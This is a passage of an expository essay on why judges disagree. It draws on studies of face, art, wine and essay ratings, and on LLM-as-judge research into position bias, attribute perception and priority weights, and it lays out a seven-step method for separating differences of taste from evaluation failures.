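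Agreement on conversation also varies more than Siro and colleagues' summary figure of about 0.7 to 0.8 suggests. It was below that range on five of GPT-4o's seven criteria and was lowest for creativity (0.40) and humour (0.49), as Li and colleagues would have predicted.

Whether the judge can settle a question matters more than whether it has a factual answer. Someone comparing two sentences has everything needed on the page, but someone judging whether a summary covers a biomedical paper accurately needs the paper and enough biology to understand it. Siro and colleagues describe a scoring prompt that contained the task, the criterion and the text to be scored, but they don't mention the source paper. If the models weren't given the paper, they could only guess at the summary's accuracy.

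Li and colleagues' results support this distinction. Their models agreed much better about moral choices than about popular misconceptions, although only the misconceptions have factual answers. Li and colleagues say the misconception questions are hard to score without more context or reference information. The moral choices may have included many that almost everyone judges alike, which would raise the agreement coefficient whether or not morality is a matter of fact.

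Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in agreement on biomedical summaries. Agreement was close to zero even on clarity and coherence, which should depend less on biology than accuracy does. The summaries may have been too alike to rank consistently. When GPT-4o scored them with and without worked examples, using criteria that models had written, its two sets of scores matched 92 per cent of the time but correlated at only 0.53. On conversation, the scores matched less often (86 per cent) but correlated at 0.89. Frequent matches with a weaker correlation are typical of a judge who gives nearly everything the same score, since a few changes can then upset the ranking.

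An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the judges each biomedical paper with a checked list of its main findings, and by including some summaries with deliberate errors. If agreement on accuracy rose sharply with the list, as agreement between o3 and the experts did once o3 had a reference solution, the models had lacked a way to check the facts. If adding the errors raised agreement just as much without the list, the original summaries had been too similar to rank.

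## What the remaining disagreement consists of

Two examiners who disagree about 17 × 24 can check the answer by redoing the calculation. Ruth and Omar can't check their scores for a story that way, but scoring it a second time would show how much of their disagreement is stable.

### Rating the same faces a week apart

Hönekopp asked 31 people to rate photographs of 77 faces for attractiveness, from 1 to 7, to separate private from shared taste. A week later they rated the same faces in a new random order, so that he could distinguish lasting preferences from error.

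These judges agreed with themselves across two rounds far more than they agreed with one another. Shared taste (S) had a variance of 0.72, private taste (P) 0.69, and error (N) 0.39. With these values, the formula for agreement predicts a correlation of 0.72 / 1.80 = 0.40 between two judges, which matches the observed correlation. It predicts 0.78 between a judge's two rounds, where the observed correlation was 0.74.

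Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the private share of stable taste, P / (S + P). It was 0.49 in this experiment, 0.56 in a second with faces and judges from several ethnic groups, and 0.44 in a third with 100 students. These figures exclude differences in leniency. If judges who rate every face lower also like the faces less, leniency counts as private taste and the index rises to 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57. The third experiment gives some support for this assumption. People looked longer at attractive faces, and judges who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer, although the correlations were weak (0.23 to 0.31).

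The index depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the index rose to 0.84. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. Nearly all of the change came from the shared component, which was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the extreme ones. The personal component barely changed (0.64 and 0.68). A statement such as "half of taste is private" therefore describes the set of faces as much as the judges. The absolute size of P seems to be a more stable measure.

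### Paintings, buildings and voices

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same procedure with 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. The participants were 95 women, mostly psychology students. The results below come from the participants, about half, who rated the pictures by their own taste. The last column, calculated from the published variances, shows how much of the disagreement between two judges was stable.

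| Material | S | P | N | Private share of stable taste | Stable share of what judges did not share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp, first experiment) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 64% |
| Faces (Hönekopp, second) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Faces (Hönekopp, third) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 57% |
| Faces (Leder) | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder) | 0.46 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 67% |

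Two people's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for the faces. Carelessness explains little of that gap, because noise was only somewhat higher for the paintings, while the personal component was twice as large. Restriction of range can't explain all of it either, because in Hönekopp's reanalysis, using a narrower set of faces left the personal component almost unchanged.

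Other kinds of picture fall between these two. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared preferences for faces, landscapes, building exteriors and interiors, and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated the images in one task and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen in another. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes.

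Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the agreement figures from the open data. The average correlation between one person and the rest of the group was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. These figures look higher than correlations between two individuals because a group's average contains less noise. They are not shares of variance, but if the groups were large, squaring them gives rough shares of about 0.72 for faces and 0.10 for artworks.

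People were about equally consistent when they rated each kind of image again, so inconsistent ratings don't explain why they agreed less about art. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily behaviour in similar ways, whereas buildings and paintings don't, so individual histories can have more influence on how people judge them. Bruder and colleagues tested whether this idea extends to voices. They expected 62 listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist everywhere, and least about opera. The listeners agreed about opera roughly as much as about lullabies, and they agreed less about pop. The division between natural and artificial things may not extend to sound, or opera may have been a poor example of the artificial.

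These experiments show that a large part of disagreement about pictures is stable for at least a week. They provide less evidence about competent judges, because Leder and colleagues' participants answered only about a third of the questions on a short art quiz correctly and were all treated as non-experts. People can also recognise a painting they have seen before and remember roughly what they thought of it, which would make some noise look like stable taste.

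### The same wine three times

Wine allows a stricter test, because a judge given unlabelled glasses can't tell which came from the same bottle. The winemaker Robert Hodgson ran such a test at a large Californian competition and reported it in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Over four years, he had the organisers hide three glasses from one bottle in a flight of about thirty wines. Between 65 and 70 experienced judges took part each year.

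Only about one judge in ten scored all three glasses within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Hodgson also analysed the panels' scores and found that the awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels.

A judge's standards don't change over one flight, so this variation is noise. It also limits agreement between judges, because two equally erratic judges can't be expected to agree more closely than each agrees with herself, even when they have the same taste. An observer who saw only that the judges disagreed about the medals might have attributed the disagreement to differences in taste.

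The students may have rated paintings more consistently than the experts rated wines because the tasks differed, not because the students have steadier taste. Tasting thirty wines in a row tires the palate, and a wine tastes different after a sweet or sour one. Competition entries may also be closer in quality than a set of paintings chosen to include liked and disliked ones, and a small change in score can move a wine across a medal boundary. Still, the experiment shows that the remaining disagreement between judges isn't necessarily a difference in taste, even when they are experienced and work in a professional setting.

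### Readers who wanted different things from an essay

If a difference between two judges is stable, it is more than a slip, but the stability doesn't show what causes it. Ruth and Omar might notice different things in a story, or they might notice the same things and care about different ones.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton looked for the second kind of difference. They had 53 readers grade 300 essays by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were teachers of English, social science and natural science, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Each reader had no list of criteria and graded by their own idea of merit.

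About a third of the essays received every grade from 1 to 9, and none received fewer than five different grades. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. Among the English teachers it was higher but still modest, at 0.41.

Diederich and his colleagues then used factor analysis, a method that finds groups in a table of correlations, to identify readers who tended to favour the same essays. They found five groups, and readers' comments on the essays helped to show what each group valued. One cared mainly about ideas, another about form (organisation and analysis), a third about flavour (style and personality), a fourth about mechanics such as grammar and punctuation, and a fifth about the choice of words.

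Some of the disagreement was systematic, because readers who graded at random would have no reason to favour the same essays and so would not form groups like these. The name "personal component" can therefore be misleading. A reader who cares most about ideas departs from the average of all 53 readers along with others who share that priority.

The analysis only partly shows at which step the readers began to disagree. Readers who valued mechanics and readers who valued ideas may have agreed about which essays had the worst spelling, or they may not have noticed the same errors. To find out, a researcher has to ask readers to judge each quality separately as well as give an overall grade.

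### Seeing the same things and choosing differently

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public collections. Each judge chose the better response in a pair and, in separate queries, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. The paper calls the attribute comparisons "perception" and the importance a judge attaches to each attribute "prioritization".

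Nineteen judges compared one pair of answers to a request for a home workout. Eight preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful. These judges seem to have wanted different things from a workout plan.

Across the whole collection, two judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons analysed when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus".

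The researchers asked about each attribute twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and analysed a comparison only if each judge picked the same response both times. When judges chose different winners, only 22 per cent of the possible comparisons met this condition. When the researchers used only one reading of each attribute, agreement fell from 85.9 to 69.5 per cent.

The filter removes passing noise from the attribute judgements but not from the overall choices, which each judge made only once. On matched items with single readings for both, judges agreed on 76.5 per cent of attributes and 76.7 per cent of winners, so agreement was no higher on attributes. The filtered result therefore shows that two judges who each have a steady view of an attribute usually have the same one, not that attributes are generally easier to agree about than winners. Some of the disagreement about winners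 might also have disappeared if the judges had chosen twice.

### Where the hidden consensus breaks down

Agreement was also below the high average in some important cases. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on only 66.0 per cent of comparisons of final-answer correctness and 64.2 per cent of comparisons of factual accuracy, where chance would give 50 per cent. The next table compares agreement over all pairs with agreement when the winners differed. Its figures differ slightly from those above because it excludes two models with a strong position bias.

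| Attribute | All pairs | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Level of detail | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 71.9% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |
| Internal consistency | 78.5% | 60.3% |

Judges recognised the longer response whether or not they agreed about which was better, but their agreement about correctness fell sharply when they chose different winners. A natural explanation is that one judge sometimes missed a mistake. Judges who liked a response for other reasons may also have been more inclined to believe it. Either way, the judges disagree about facts, and where one response is more accurate, one of them is wrong.

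Such direct conflicts were uncommon. When the two judges picked different winners, both had a steady view of factual accuracy in only 16 per cent of cases. They disagreed about accuracy in about 36 per cent of those, or roughly 6 per cent of all splits. This is a low estimate of how often factual error mattered, because it leaves out every case in which one judge spotted a mistake and the other had no steady view.

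### Weights that belong to the judge

To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. Each attribute counts as +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no steady verdict. The model is

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇),

where the d's are the attribute comparisons, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If Omar's weight for prose is large, a story with better prose will usually win his vote even if its plot is worse.

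The weights were highly reproducible, with estimated reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986 when Cao and colleagues fitted them separately on two halves of the data. Different judges' weights, however, correlated at only 0.609 on average. To see how much of the shortfall from 1 came from estimation error, the researchers simulated judges with identical priorities. The simulated judges' fitted weights correlated at 0.944, so estimation error does not explain most of the shortfall.

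To test whether the judges' weights differed only because they perceived the attributes differently, Cao and colleagues replaced every judge's attribute comparisons with the majority view and refitted the weights. The correlation between judges was 0.575, and the refitted model predicted their choices almost as well as before (82.0 per cent against 82.2). Correctness had less weight than following instructions for Gemma-4-31B, and less than empathy for Gemma-3-27B.

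Priorities therefore seem to be a source of disagreement among these judges, though perhaps not the main one. In a further test, the researchers replaced a judge's weights with another model's, and prediction accuracy fell from 82.2 to 79.9 per cent. When they replaced its attribute comparisons instead, accuracy fell to 73.9 per cent. As Cao and colleagues point out, the two substitutions are not of equal size, so they can't settle which source matters more. But they make it hard to claim that the judges agree on how the attributes compare and differ only in how they weight them.

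A more direct comparison suggests that both sources contribute. The researchers selected cases in which two judges had steady views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent over the full collection. Different weights could explain the remaining splits, but so could noise in the single overall choice or attributes on which one judge had no steady view.

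The evidence that people behave in the same way is limited. Seven people judged 23 pairs, 21 of which the researchers had chosen because the models disagreed about them. On those 21, the people agreed on 57.6 per cent of winners and 92.8 per cent of attributes. But they answered only two or three attribute questions per pair, and the researchers had picked cases where the differences were easy to inspect. The study shows that people can share observations and still choose different winners, but not how often this happens.

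### Predicting one expert's departures from the group

If an expert's disagreement with colleagues follows from stable priorities, someone who has seen enough of that expert's verdicts should be able to predict the next one. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* describes a test of this with about 300 product ideas that language-model systems generated from patents. The evaluators had at least five years' experience in language technology, computer science or materials chemistry. They scored the ideas on six dimensions, using a rubric that described each score.

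The rubric did not bring the evaluators into agreement. In language technology, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers needed the product to 0.48 for the size of the market. In materials chemistry, it ranged from −0.28 for technical validity to 0.46 for innovativeness.

The researchers report that experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half, and take this as a sign of structure. But they measured that agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of ideas on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two experts who each chose half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, whereas random scoring gives an alpha near zero. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from changing the measure.

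The comparison between automatic judges is more informative. A "personalized" judge was a language model that received up to nine ideas scored by the target expert before it scored a new one. An "aggregate" judge received the same number of examples, scored by other experts. No example came from the same patent as the new idea. The first pair of columns below shows the share of the expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half, where guessing would give about 0.50. The second pair shows alpha between the expert and GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested separately.

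| Dimension | Overlap, aggregate | Overlap, personalized | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.594 | 0.638 | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 0.455 | 0.621 | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.681 | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.660 | 0.638 | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| Customer need | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.486 | 0.667 | 0.048 | 0.257 |

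An expert's own history helped most with market size, where it improved both measures in the table considerably. On innovativeness, other experts' examples worked as well or better. This may be because the experts largely shared a standard of innovation, as their alphas for it were fairly high (0.33 in language technology and 0.46 in materials chemistry). On competitive advantage, the personalized judge did slightly worse on both measures.

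The personalized judge learned, in part, how strict the expert was. In one example, an expert gave an idea for customising medical-record software a 2 for innovativeness. The personalized judge also gave it a 2, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea in much the same way but applied different standards. Strictness can't explain the gains in the overlap columns, however, because every expert's top half contains half of the ideas no matter how harsh the expert is. On technical validity and market size, the personalized judge must have learned something about which ideas the expert preferred.

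One expert's departures from the group are therefore partly predictable on some questions. We don't know how much more could be predicted, because the study reports no repeat scoring by the same expert. An alpha of 0.40 might be close to the highest possible if experts repeat their own scores as inconsistently as Hodgson's wine judges, or far below it if they are as consistent as people rating faces.

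### Stable mistakes

All of these methods identify differences that persist, and mistakes can persist too. For example, judges in Hönekopp's second experiment rated faces of their own race slightly higher than judges of other races did (3.5 against 3.3 on average). This favouritism counts as private taste in the analysis, just as a liking for large eyes would, though Hume would have called it prejudice.

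Leder and colleagues asked their other group of participants to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people in general would. That question has a factual answer, at least roughly, so persistent differences between participants can't all be legitimate. Yet for the abstract paintings the personal component was still 0.97, more than twice the shared component of 0.45. Participants apparently had steady but conflicting ideas of what other people like. Some may have pictured different "others", or failed to set their own taste aside. Similarly, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* reports a personal contribution to judgements of people's ages, though smaller than the shared one.

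Machines can be consistently wrong as well. Cao and colleagues left two small models out of their main analysis because both chose the second response about 80 per cent of the time, even after the researchers swapped the order. This bias was predictable and unrelated to the text. Asking in both orders exposes it, but would not expose a bias towards long answers, because the longer answer remains longer in either position. A length bias would therefore pass the check and appear as a reproducible weight for verbosity, indistinguishable from a real priority.

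Personalisation would preserve the same kinds of error. Omar's half-understood rule that a story must never change its point of view would affect his scores every time. A language model given nine of those scores might well learn the rule, and would then predict his verdicts better than a model trained on scores from readers who knew when the rule didn't apply.

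## How to tell a difference of judgement from a failed evaluation

Omar consistently applies his rule that a story must never change its point of view, even where it makes no sense, so asking him to score the stories again wouldn't expose the problem. An editor needs several tests to tell whether Ruth and Omar differ in judgement or one of them has failed, because each test catches something the others miss.

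*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a paper on disagreement between annotators, groups the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. The sources can interact, as when readers from different backgrounds interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. The seven steps below cover all three sources. Their order matters because judges' verdicts are no longer independent once they have seen one another's reasons, so they don't see them until the fifth step.

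Suppose that Ruth and Omar each pick the better story in 100 pairs and disagree about 40 of them.

### Step 1: repeat the judgement

After a few weeks, the editor has both of them judge the pairs again, with the order of the stories in each pair reversed. A judge who changes her verdict on a pair either has no settled view of it or has been favouring whichever story comes first. Reversing the order is especially important with language models, because some strongly favour one position.

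A single repetition isn't enough. If Omar has a firm preference and Ruth is in effect tossing a coin, she will still give the same verdict twice half the time, so half of their disagreements will look stable even though Ruth has no real preference. With four readings in all, two in each order, she will repeat her first verdict every time in only one case in eight, or (1/2)³.

Suppose the editor uses four readings and sets aside 12 of the 40 disagreements because one of the judges changes their answer between readings. If all 12 were coin-tosses by one judge, they are about seven-eighths of all such coin-tosses, so roughly two more remain by chance among the other 28 disagreements.

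The editor should also repeat the other 60 pairs. Two judges who are both guessing agree half the time, so some of the agreements are luck. If the editor repeats only the disagreements, agreement will rise or stay the same, whatever the judges do.

A strict test also discards real but weak preferences. If Ruth prefers one story in four out of five readings, she has only about a 41 per cent chance of giving the same verdict four times in a row.

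### Step 2: check that the judges read the task alike

Judges can read the same instructions differently without noticing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether edited sentences claimed more than the evidence allowed. In one batch of 46, most edits added a phrase describing something the sentence had already named. One annotator thought 32 of the edited sentences claimed more than the evidence allowed, while the other two hardly ever thought so. That annotator had agreed with the others on about 88 per cent of the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions left open whether naming a thing more precisely counts as claiming more.

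Sometimes evaluators disagree because the request is underspecified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe a user who told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one response the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it imitated the program's command prompt. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and the request can be read either way. Zhang and colleagues found underspecified requests in 20 per cent of the disagreements they examined in one dataset and 22 per cent in another.

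To find such gaps, the editor can ask Ruth and Omar to restate the task in their own words and then to rule on a few test cases where different readings would lead to different answers. They might disagree about whether a detailed outline counts as a story, or whether "better" means better for the magazine's subscribers or better in the judge's own opinion. Suppose Ruth has been choosing for the subscribers and Omar for himself. If 5 of their 28 disagreements disappear once the editor explains which she wants, 23 remain.

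With a language model as the judge, it is harder to tell a confusing task from a confused model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest giving the model's instructions to two people who had no part in preparing the answer key. If these people depart from the key at a rate h and the model at a rate m, the part of the model's error rate that they attribute to the task is

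m × h / (h + m).

If people are wrong on 10 per cent of the items and the model is wrong on 30 per cent, the task accounts for 7.5 points of the model's error and the model itself for 22.5. Xu, Liu and colleagues calculate this split separately for errors of one step on an ordered scale and for larger errors, which are more likely to reflect a real misunderstanding.

Having new people try the task is a good idea, but the formula is more of a convention than a measurement. When people and the model have the same error rate, it always attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether they got the same items wrong or different ones. Comparing their errors item by item would be more informative.

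### Step 3: plant known flaws and meaningless changes

The editor doesn't know the right verdict on most pairs of stories, but she can make pairs with a known answer by altering a story and comparing it with the original. In one copy, she has a character who died on page 3 answer the telephone on page 9. In another, she changes only the typeface. A competent judge should rate the first copy below the original and the second equal to it.

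Chen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges in this way, on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. An edit to a sentence such as "The method may improve performance in this basin" could widen the claim to all basins, or strengthen it by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Harmless edits changed the format, the register or the order of clauses. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether each edit changed the claim, so the experiment didn't rely on one model to grade another.

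Chen and colleagues report two figures for each judge:

- **S**, the share of harmless edits after which the judge kept its verdict;
- **R**, the share of meaningful edits after which the judge changed it.

(This S is unrelated to the shared component S.) Neither figure is useful alone, because a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect R and an S of zero. The judges gave graded scores, so Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict unchanged on at least 90 per cent of the harmless edits.

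On average, S was 0.945 and R only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56 per cent of the meaningful edits, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, to 9 per cent. The judges noticed a widened claim (0.383) more often than a more forceful one (0.262), and reacted to the removal of a hedge such as "may" 21 per cent of the time. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models might do considerably better.

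Low sensitivity can produce a lot of agreement. If two judges each independently notice 31.9 per cent of the flaws, they will agree on about 57 per cent of the flawed sentences. In more than four-fifths of those agreements, both have missed the flaw.

Edits that leave the meaning unchanged were hard to make. Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences with empty words, but the model that wrote the padding used phrases like "as is often observed", which add a new claim. A filter removed most of these phrases, but the annotators still couldn't agree about the longer sentences, and Chen and colleagues dropped both edits that changed length. Their remaining harmless edits therefore don't test for a bias towards long answers, although such a bias may be common. In the same paper, a simple program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation predicted about two-thirds of the human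 votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would get half. Chen and colleagues suggest that these votes may have largely reflected a preference about length, though they can't rule out that their account of which labels are easy to predict is incomplete.

Planted flaws only work when everyone agrees that they are flaws. Ruth and Omar would both object to a dead man talking on the telephone. A clumsy sentence wouldn't work, because they disagree partly about how much clumsy sentences matter. Planting flaws therefore doesn't directly settle any of the 23 disputes. But if Omar always spots errors like the dead man and Ruth misses half of them, the editor has reason to look closely at Ruth's verdicts wherever the plot was decisive.

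### Step 4: check the facts in each judge's reasons

People with different tastes can still check whether a reason is true. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to write a one-sentence explanation as they gave each label. Chew and colleagues later analysed these labels. One item was about whether Jesuits in Asia had helped to convert the local population. An annotator labelled it "entailment" because both sentences suggested that "the speaker does not understand", but neither sentence has a speaker. All four annotators later rejected the explanation, including the one who had written it.

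In the magazine's case, the editor asks the judges for their reasons and checks them against the stories. Omar rejected one story because he thought its narrator never finds the letter, but she finds it on page 6. The editor shows him only that page and lets him judge again. As with the missed clue earlier, the disagreement comes off the list only if he changes his verdict. Suppose 8 of the 23 disagreements turn out to rest on misreadings, which leaves 15.

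A judge can give true reasons for an unsound verdict. The stated reasons may not be what moved the judge. Chen and colleagues cite research in which model judges followed planted information about a text's author without mentioning it. Reasons also leave out whatever the judge overlooked. If Omar never noticed the clue on page 2, everything he writes about the story could still be true.

Xu, Santosh and Plank report that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets should count as pure annotation error, but they cite Zhang and colleagues for this, who measured something else.

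Zhang and colleagues took cases from the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which annotators preferred different responses, and sorted them by hand into ten categories by cause. One category, "errors", covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts or garbled text, and accounted for 14 per cent of the cases in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. No category covers annotators who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, so the study provides no estimate of how often that happened.

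Annotators may disagree about a faulty response because one of them missed the fault, which is a failure, or because both saw it and disagree about how much it matters, which may not be. The other categories can include failures too. The most common was verbosity (38 and 44 per cent), and an annotator who prefers the shorter answer may value brevity or may not have read the longer one to the end. The categories also overlap, and their percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

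Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that style and unclear requests play a part in most of these disagreements, but it doesn't follow that annotators' mistakes cause fewer than a quarter of them.

### Step 5: show the judges one another's reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured annotators' mistakes more directly. In a second round, the annotators reviewed their own and one another's explanations, shown without names, and decided whether each made sense for its label. They worked separately and didn't have to agree.

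The annotators did not reaffirm 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 11 per cent. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label on an item as an error if no annotator who had given it reaffirmed any explanation for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, about 15 per cent. After these corrections, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the variation remained.

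| Labels included | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 0.35 |
| Those that their own authors reaffirmed | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 |

The starting figure is low partly by design, because every item came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing the labels most people reject leaves labels that people agree about. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of mistakes, because it depends on people changing their minds about their own work.

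In one case, an annotator withdrew an explanation without pressure from a majority. Four annotators had to decide whether a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought it did and gave an explanation, which two of the other three accepted, but the annotator then withdrew it. The other explanations included the point that the text gives a lower limit and no upper one, which may have changed the annotator's mind.

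A "neutral" label means that the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. In 92 cases, an annotator stood by this label although most of the others had not accepted it. These annotators may have had a stricter idea of what follows from a sentence, or a lasting misconception about it.

The design can't show why people changed their minds. Some may have been persuaded by a reason, and others may have noticed their own mistake on rereading. The magazine's editor can tell these two cases apart because she has already done the repetitions in step 1.

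Discussion settles only some disagreements. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann and colleagues had online workers discuss texts they had labelled differently, in one fairly objective task and one subjective one. Whether the workers could settle a case depended on how divided they were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued. Discussion also tended to make their answers more accurate.

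But people also yield to others without being given a reason. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They almost never got this wrong on their own, but when several actors had first given the same wrong answer, participants repeated it about a third of the time. They repeated it much less often when they could write their answers privately.

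If Ruth is senior to Omar and they settle their 15 remaining disputes in a meeting, he may defer to her on ten of them. The editor would see disagreement fall by two-thirds and might conclude that most of it had been error. But the agreement would be false, because Omar would have learned nothing about the stories and would make his original choices again if he judged them alone next month.

Several precautions make this less likely. The editor can pass the reasons on in writing, without names, and list each reason once so nobody can count its supporters. She can ask anyone who withdraws a verdict to explain what they had missed, and have them judge the pair again in private some weeks later. She can also include a few reasons that sound plausible but are false. If Omar withdraws as readily for those as for the real ones, his other withdrawals are weak evidence that he had missed something.

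Suppose that Ruth and Omar read each other's reasons under these conditions and both stand by their verdicts on all 15 pairs.

### Step 6: change the instrument

Some disagreement comes from how judges have to give their verdicts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares scoring against a rubric with choosing the better of two texts, in a field where experts are expensive and care about the difference.

The researchers took 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. Practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the results. For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work with a rubric that other legal experts had written, or compared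 them in pairs.

The researchers combined the lawyers' verdicts on each task into a ranking of the three levels and correlated it with the intended order. The average correlation was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95 per cent interval 0.494 to 1.021). Random rankings would average zero, so the rubrics did little better than chance. The comparisons did about as well as a method that ranked the levels correctly in 25 of 30 tasks and swapped two neighbouring levels in the other five. The comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for the rubrics.

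This result is surprising because one would expect a checklist to work in a codified domain. The lawyers may have been applying unwritten standards that a rubric doesn't cover. People also tend to find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one.

However, the "right" order is only the order the researchers asked Claude for. When GPT-5.4 compared pieces from neighbouring levels, it preferred the supposedly better one only 69% and 67% of the time, so the levels overlapped a good deal. Instructions to write excellent work may also change the style in ways that a reader comparing pieces notices without weighing the law. All six qualities also rose and fell together, so the lawyers never had to judge a memo that was deep but imprecise. A rubric might have helped more with such a memo.

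*JudgmentBench* also can't show whether comparisons make lawyers agree with one another, because each task had 50 versions at each level and no two lawyers compared the same pair.

Ruth and Omar have been comparing whole stories, so the editor now has them score the stories in the 15 disputed pairs separately for plot, prose and character. If they give similar scores on all three but still choose different winners, they probably weight the three differently, as the model judges did in the earlier research on attributes. If Omar's scores favour the story he rejected, his verdict depends on how he is asked to judge, and the editor shouldn't treat either verdict as his settled view.

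Neither form of judgement is neutral. Xu, Santosh and Plank warn that comparisons tend to favour assertive or showy responses, and recommend collecting several kinds of judgement. A disagreement that appears in both forms at least does not come from one form alone.

### Step 7: test whether one standard or several fit what is left

With enough judges, the pattern of their disagreements can show whether they are all aiming at one target. Chew and colleagues set out the two possibilities as equations. If there is a single shared truth, the score that judge i gives item j on occasion t is

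Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ is the item's true value, βⱼ the error that the item tends to cause in everybody, ρᵢ the judge's standing tendency, such as leniency, and σᵢⱼₜ passing noise. If each judge has a truth of his or her own, μⱼ gives way to

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is judge i's lasting departure from the common view of item j.

No number of scores can separate the true value μⱼ from the common error βⱼ, because both depend only on the item. Scores also can't separate Omar's taste from his stable mistakes about particular stories, because δᵢⱼ would include both.

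To test which description fits, Chew and colleagues used the second round of VariErr, in which annotators accepted or rejected one another's labels. They modelled the log-odds that judge k accepts labeller i's label for item j as

α + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ,

where α is a constant. The last term is large if certain people regularly accept each other's labels more than their general habits would predict. Under a single truth, most of the variance should lie between items, because some are hard for everyone. Under individual truths, the labeller and pair terms should be much larger than the item term. This is what they found (the percentages are calculated from their variances):

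| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

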